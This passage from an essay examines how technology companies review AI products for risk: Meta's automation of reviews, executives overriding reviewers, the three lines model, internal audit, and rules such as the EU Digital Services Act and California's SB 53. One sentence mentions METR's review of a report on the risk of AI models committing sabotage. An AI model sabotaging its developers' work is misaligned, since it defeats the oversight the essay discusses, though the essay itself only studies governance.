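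Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts would still handle new and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. But the internal documents showed that it was considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Meta might have meant to automate only the simplest cases in those areas. The 90% figure could also fit its reply if most of the changes Meta reviews are trivial.

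There are good arguments for some automation. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, because "humans can only do so much", but that people should check the systems. Krieger also saw room to streamline reviews, but thought their quality would suffer if Meta went too far.

In February 2025, The Information reported that Meta's privacy teams might lose their say over delaying launches, according to EMARKETER. That October, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk division. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) describes a memo in which Michel Protti, the executive in charge, told staff that automation had made the results more accurate and reliable. AI would now review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would still review high-risk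 or novel products.

Protti (2026) gave a fuller defence the following March in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. Meta does tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and experts used to spend hours on forms before a review could begin. AI now fills in much of the paperwork, finds the relevant rules and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. Protti wrote that in most cases AI does "a first pass" and experts check its accuracy. That sounds like more human involvement than the "instant decision" of 2025, but he did not say whether experts check every case or only a sample.

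Protti's post gives no error rate, but suppose, as an invented example, that Meta conducts 30,000 reviews a year, automates 27,000 of them, and wrongly approves 1% of those, or 270. If experts checked a random 500 of the automated reviews, they would find about five mistakes. This would give Meta a rough idea of the error rate but leave about 265 mistakes undiscovered. If the experts checked after launch, even the five might already have affected users.

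Meta has published figures for a different automated system, which reviews changes to its computer code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that AI tools had helped engineers write code faster than their colleagues could check it. The automated reviewer, RADAR, assessed more than 535,000 changes and put over 331,000 of them into use. Serious incidents were one-fiftieth as common among the changes it reviewed as among the others. A large difference is expected, because RADAR is designed to approve only changes it rates as low-risk. The result still suggests that software can sort routine changes from dangerous ones when failures are easy to see, as when a service crashes, but it is much harder to see that a feature is slowly making teenagers unhappy.

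The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, makes a related objection in *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, arguing that AI cannot accurately assess risks that depend on how people and technology interact. Meta's moderators offer some support for this. They say the company's AI moderation, a separate system, often misunderstands nuance, though Meta says its newest tools make fewer mistakes than people do (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

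Automation addresses some of the problems reviewers described in the interviews. It can start early in a project, keep sending messages, and apply the same questions to friendly and hostile teams. But it gives more power to the product team, which supplies the answers and wants to launch. Microsoft also uses software to determine which rules apply to a product, but says experts from outside the team still review the product before release. At Meta, an employee who might have asked a difficult question may never see the project.

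Legal duties have protected the existence of Meta's reviews better than its reviewers' jobs. A 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission has required the company to review products for privacy, but it did not prevent the automation or the job cuts. The internal documents said that Meta's Irish headquarters would continue to make decisions about products and user data for the European Union, which has stricter rules for online platforms.

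### Should executives have the last word?

Some people would say that reviewers should lose fairly often. Delay hurts the company and the people who would benefit from the product. The participant who was paid to go fast also said that competitors released something every week and that a company that took three years over a product would die. A reviewer with a veto might be too cautious, because people are much more likely to notice a harmful product that the reviewer approved than a useful one that arrives six months late.

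The interviews contain little evidence that reviewers were too cautious, but the researchers spoke mainly to people responsible for ethics, who are unlikely to accuse themselves of that. Most also lacked a veto and faced consequences for slowing anyone down, which gave them an incentive to object too little. One reviewer said product teams often feared that fairness work would make their models less accurate, but he had not seen this happen in practice.

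There are better reasons for leaving the final decision to executives. Reviewers may disagree. A fairness reviewer might want the photo app's team to collect data on users' race, while a privacy reviewer wants it to collect as little data as possible, so someone senior to both has to choose. An executive can also fund a repair and answer to the board if the choice turns out badly. Some reviewers might welcome handing over the decision. The man who left his company complained that people in his position, who were often too junior to make such decisions, had to tell teams to cancel launches.

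Several groups at the conference workshop held by Rakova and colleagues proposed the opposite. They wanted individual employees, internal committees, investors and board members to be able to stop an AI system, with no one able to overrule them. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so they were probably more sympathetic to reviewers than most people in the industry. If so many people could each block a product, a company might struggle to release anything controversial, however useful.

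Executives have their own bias because they have a duty to shareholders, and a harm to someone who isn't a customer may cost the company nothing unless it leads to a fine, a lawsuit or a scandal. Executives also need to hear the reviewers' real opinion to make a fair trade-off, so it matters whether Google's leaders saw the recommendation to block Bard.

Even a well-informed executive should probably not be free to accept every harm for business reasons. Launching the photo app with a small gap in accuracy might be reasonable if users know about it and the team is collecting more pictures. But if the app let a stalker identify strangers in the street, a promising sales forecast would be a poor reason to release it.

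## Would a more independent audit function make reviews harder to override?

An internal audit function that reports to the board would make it harder for managers to hide an override. Managers could still override a review, because internal auditors don't approve launches. Auditors check whether the required reviews took place, whether anyone altered the findings, and whether the company fixed the problems it promised to fix.

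### Which line do the reviewers belong to?

In the three lines model, the first line is the people who make and sell a product. The second is specialists, such as a compliance team, who help, monitor and challenge the first. The third is internal audit.

The three lines of defense model probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s and became popular after the 2007–2008 financial crisis (Schuett, 2022, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*). The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) replaced its earlier paper on the model in July 2026. The IIA's *Statements of Position* describe the board as the new version's main audience. The new version keeps the three lines and gives more guidance on independence and accountability.

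Neither Google nor Microsoft has published its own version of the model for AI, so the table places their teams by what each one does and whom it reports to.

| Line | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| First | Product teams and their specialists; DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Product teams and their responsible-AI champions |
| Second | Central reviewers of applications; the AI responsibility team | Office of Responsible AI; Sensitive Uses team; AI Red Team |
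| Third | Alphabet's internal audit function | Microsoft's internal audit function |

The second line is part of management, as IIA-Australia's *Factsheet CAE Roadblocks 2026* (2026) makes clear, though it can look independent because its members don't build the product. Suppose a photo app's reviewers report to the company's top lawyer. The lawyer may be more willing than the head of the app to delay a launch, but both work for the chief executive, who can cut the reviewers' budget or move them elsewhere. The same is true if the reviewers report to the head of public policy. So Google's 2026 decision to move its responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs gave the team a different boss without making it a third line.

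Microsoft says the leaders of its corporate responsibility commitments report to Brad Smith, who reports to Satya Nadella. The board committee that oversees responsible AI gets its information largely from these managers.

A team's place in the three lines model also depends on its power to decide. Schuett puts lawyers in the first line if they are responsible for the company's legal compliance, and in the second if they only advise. A forum that approves models is making a management decision, so it belongs in the first line. Mims (2026) explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that internal auditors must not make such decisions. An auditor who had approved the photo app could hardly give the board an impartial opinion on whether the approval was sound. A company that wants both a veto and an independent check therefore needs a separate team for each.

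Alphabet and Microsoft already have internal audit functions, but Schuett wrote in 2022 that such teams often neglected the risks AI poses to society. Microsoft's policy subjects its most advanced models to "independent internal audit". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company half marks for this, because it was unclear whether the auditors examine how well the risk controls work or only whether staff follow the procedure.

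### One finding, two routes

Suppose a reviewer recommends delaying the photo app, two weeks before launch, because it groups darker faces less accurately than lighter ones.

If the finding goes up through management, the reviewer sends it to the head of the responsible-AI team, who summarises it for a vice-president. The vice-president approves the launch with a warning to users. If the reviewer's boss objects, a council of executives settles the dispute. Months later, a board committee may see a slide with the year's total of 500 products reviewed. The reviewer's recommendation can disappear without anyone lying, because busy people at every level have a good reason to shorten what they pass on. At Google, a manager at the first of these steps reportedly removed the recommendation to block Bard.

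The second route starts when the reviewer contacts internal audit, or when an auditor finds the case while checking a sample of launch files. The auditors compare the reviewer's original document with the version the executives saw. They ask who changed it, why, and whether company rules allowed the change. The head of internal audit then reports to the board's audit committee, whose members are mostly non-executive directors. The committee can ask the chief executive for an explanation or insist that decision-makers see unedited recommendations in future.

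This route may be too slow to affect the launch in question. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez et al.) estimates that even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. By then the photo app would have been on sale for at least a month, unless the head of audit had alerted the committee before the review was finished. The main benefit would come at later launches, because a vice-president who expects auditors to compare the two versions has a good reason to leave the recommendation in.

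The directors might also read everything and agree with the vice-president. The company would still have overridden its reviewer, but the people legally responsible for overseeing risk would have known about it.

### Schuett's argument

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, has made the most detailed case for using internal audit in this way. In the 2022 paper, he argues that clear roles would expose risks that nobody is managing, for instance because two teams each think the other is. He acknowledges that this argument rests on plausibility, since there is little evidence to test it.

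*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes three benefits for companies that build the most advanced models. First, auditors could find safety practices that seem sound but don't work. A company might fail to test for a dangerous ability, or test for it in a laboratory setting that doesn't reflect real use. The people who built the model might also interpret worrying results too generously. Auditors could attend the meetings where staff discuss the results and challenge those interpretations.

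Auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety policy. Several developers have promised to pause if their safeguards are inadequate for a model's abilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the staff who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate.

The second benefit is a better-informed board. Most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. A chief risk officer can tell them how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit can tell them how far to trust that estimate. Schuett's example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023. Some members reportedly felt he had withheld important information. Schuett admits nobody can say what, if anything, an internal audit function would have changed.

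Third, internal audit could receive reports from whistleblowers. For example, an engineer might believe a model is dangerous while the research lead threatens to fire anyone who says so. The engineer could tell internal auditors, who don't work for the research lead and can take the matter to the board. Sensitive technical details would also stay inside the company. Schuett notes that internal auditors don't typically do this job.

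He also lists three limits. Internal audit adds friction, senior managers can capture it informally, and its value depends on the skill and willingness of the people who do it. He thinks the benefits outweigh these problems, but says external auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards should supplement internal audit. He also expects that regulation will eventually be necessary.

### Does internal audit work in other industries?

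Many organisations use the three lines model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it helps companies achieve their risk objectives. He cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88%, and 96% among financial institutions.

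The evidence for internal audit itself is somewhat better. One study of 37 multinational companies in Germany compared audited business units with unaudited ones in the same company, and managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. This is encouraging, but it measures managers' opinions, and an audit may make managers feel safer without reducing the risk. Other studies have linked internal audit to stronger controls and better detection of fraud. Auditors can look for fraud in financial records, but unfairness in a photo app may leave no record unless someone tests for it.

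Wells Fargo, an American bank, had an internal audit department while its staff, under pressure from sales targets, opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. A 2017 investigation for the bank's independent directors found that the auditors had generally judged the controls on sales practices effective. They had not tried to find out why so many employees were cheating. An auditor of AI products could make the same mistake by confirming that every product had a completed review form without asking why reviewers never recommended a delay.

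In 2015, an internal audit at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, identified a backlog of more than 8,500 security weaknesses that the company had been slow to repair, according to a 2019 report by a US Senate subcommittee. Equifax did not carry out a follow-up audit. In 2017 it failed to repair a newly announced weakness, and hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people. Gomez and colleagues use the case to warn about audits that look only at governance, since Equifax had risk registers and written procedures. The case also shows a problem for audits in general, because a correct finding achieved little when nobody checked that managers had acted on it.

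The financial crisis is harder to interpret. Poor risk management helped cause it, and some banks already had some form of the three lines model. But regulators promoted the model much more strongly afterwards, so the crisis is not a fair test of the version companies use today. Critics of the model told researchers that several layers of checking can give everyone a false sense of security, because each layer relies on the others.

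### Can auditors judge AI?

Few people are trained in both internal auditing and AI. Schuett suggests that companies teach AI to some auditors and auditing to some AI specialists. An engineer who moves into internal audit would need to avoid auditing controls they had recently helped design.

Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixed arrangement in which a permanent head of internal audit runs the programme and hires outside specialists for technical work. Companies can change the mix over time. Monzo, a British bank, used an outside firm for all its internal audits in 2018, then combined outside auditors with its own staff, and did most of the work itself by 2024.

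The skill needed also depends on what the auditors are examining. Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- Model-level audits ask whether tests of a model's dangerous abilities are reliable. They need scarce specialists and can hold up a release.
- System-level audits cover the controls around a model, such as access restrictions and monitoring. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of this work.
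- Governance-level audits cover decisions, including who can approve a release, how objections reach senior people and who can overrule them. They rely mainly on interviews and documents.

Detecting overrides is mostly governance-level work, so the shortage of specialists matters less here. An auditor doesn't need to understand face recognition to see that someone deleted a recommendation. The auditor would need a specialist's help to assess a manager's claim that a new test had made the recommendation obsolete.

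### What if teams hide the evidence?

An auditor who relies on a product team's answers may see only what the team wants to show. Schuett reports the same criticism of second-line teams, which may not realise how selective their information is. Microsoft's first inquiry into the Israeli military's use of its cloud missed evidence that a later one found, which suggests that interviews and internal documents are not always enough.

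The usual proposal is to give auditors a right to see the underlying records. For the photo app, they should be able to open the launch tool's log, every saved version of the risk assessment and the raw test results, and to interview the reviewer without a manager in the room. The auditors should also choose which cases to examine, because a team that picks its own will probably pick ones that make it look good.

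Full access creates a security problem, because a thief could get valuable secrets from an auditor's laptop. Gomez and colleagues discuss ways to reduce this risk, including different levels of access for different auditors, secure rooms, and access that expires. They also describe a compromise used when METR, an independent research group, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR relied mainly on the company's responses to a list of detailed assumptions and inspected little of the sensitive evidence directly. This protected Anthropic's secrets but left METR dependent on the company's honesty.

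Protected reporting can help because an employee who knows about a missing document can tell the auditors where to look. But employees will use the channel only if they trust the people who run it. Research from other industries has found internal auditors siding with the managers they were supposed to check. A head of audit who hopes to become finance director has a reason to avoid a fight with the chief executive, even if the audit function is formally independent.

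### How much delay would it cause?

Schuett accepts that internal audit could delay important products. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4. He thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of the methods, and that repeating the assessment could have taken weeks or months more.

He replies that haste is also expensive, pointing to the 9% fall in Alphabet's share price, which wiped out about $100 billion in market value, after Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weak support because an audit of risk controls might easily have missed the wrong answer that caused the fall, and one company's loss doesn't show that delays usually pay for themselves.

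Most audits needn't hold up a launch. Auditors can examine how the company made its last 20 release decisions while teams work on the next release. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for governance and stable systems, with more frequent checks where the risk is high or a serious incident has occurred. They note that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so an annual model audit's findings could be three releases out of date.

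More frequent audits would take engineers and safety staff away from their work. If reviewers of the photo app spent half their week answering auditors' questions, they would have less time to test it.

### What does the law require?

No general law requires a company to have internal auditors for AI. The EU's AI Act does not mention them, but European banking rules require banks to have an internal audit function. Three newer sets of rules require some kind of independent check or a protected way to raise concerns, but they cover different companies and different risks.

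| Rules | Who must comply | Independent check | Reporting channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Outside audit at least once a year | Head of compliance reports directly to the management body |
| EU code for general-purpose AI, safety and security chapter | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Someone must give the board or a similar body assurance about risk management; outside evaluators test models, with exceptions | Staff should know about the whistleblower policy |
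| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | No compulsory audit | Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel |

The Digital Services Act has the strongest audit rules of the three. It applies to Google Search, YouTube, Bing and LinkedIn, among others. Each company must pay an outside organisation to audit its compliance every year. The auditors may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and their fee may not depend on the result. If their opinion is less than fully positive, the company has a month to adopt a report on how it will respond. It must give reasons for rejecting any recommendation, and must publish both the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit.

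The Act also requires a compliance function independent of the company's operations. Its head reports directly to the management body and cannot be removed without that body's prior approval. This is much closer to an auditor's position than to that of a reviewer who works for a product executive.

Companies must also assess the risks of new features that are likely to have a critical impact before launching them. In 2024 the European Commission opened a case against TikTok because it suspected that the company had launched a rewards programme in France and Spain without this assessment. TikTok agreed to withdraw the programme from the EU. An internal reviewer who objected to the same launch might have had only company policy to cite. However, the Act covers AI only as part of a designated service, so it would not cover an AI tool that Microsoft sells to a hospital.

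The EU's general-purpose AI code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they meet their binding duties under the AI Act. Google and Microsoft have signed it. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026.

Under the chapter's eighth commitment, a signatory must assign responsibility for checking whether its risk management is adequate, and the results must go to the board or a similar body. The code gives a head of internal audit as an example, but Gomez and colleagues note that it lets the company decide the structure. Signatories must also have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none.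 The code's signs of a healthy risk culture include telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against them.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developers above its computing threshold from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use outside assessors. They must let the protected employees report concerns anonymously, update them monthly on the report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

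That last duty creates a route around management much like the one Schuett proposed. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A reviewer who thought a model could help someone make a biological weapon could use this channel, but the reviewer of the photo app could not rely on it, nor could most people who assess AI for bias.

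### Would outside auditors do better?

Outside auditors don't depend on the company for promotion, but that independence alone doesn't ensure accountability. *AI auditing* compared audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, campaigners, academics and consultancies, and found that only some led to accountability.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives the example of the UK's data protection regulator, which fined TikTok in 2023 for misusing children's data. The regulator had the legal power to impose the fine, whereas an academic with the same evidence could only have published it and hoped someone would act. The example is therefore stronger evidence for the value of legal authority than for the value of outside audits in general.

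The same paper repeats a warning by Birhane and colleagues about "audit-washing", in which powerful organisations use audits to look accountable when they are not. A company could hire a respected firm to test the photo app's security, then advertise that it had passed an independent audit without mentioning how well the app works on darker faces. The Digital Services Act makes this harder by specifying what the audit must cover, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

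Outsiders also find it harder to detect an override. Gomez and colleagues found that outside checks of advanced AI mostly cover particular abilities, safeguards or security certificates, and they saw little sign that these checks cover a company's decision-making. A tester with access to the photo app could measure the gap between lighter and darker faces, but would not know that a reviewer had already measured it and asked for a delay. An internal auditor could find the reviewer's request in the launch file.

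Schuett adds that outside auditors may lack context and usually see a company at a single moment, so he treats their audits as a supplement to internal ones. Neither he nor Gomez and colleagues measured which kind of audit finds more faults, so their comparisons are based mainly on what each kind of auditor can see and who employs them.

Internal auditors could keep a list of every adverse finding that managers rejected, with the reason and the name of the person who decided. An outside firm would check a random sample of launch files for overrides missing from the list. The company could then publish the total number of overrides each year without revealing its product plans.
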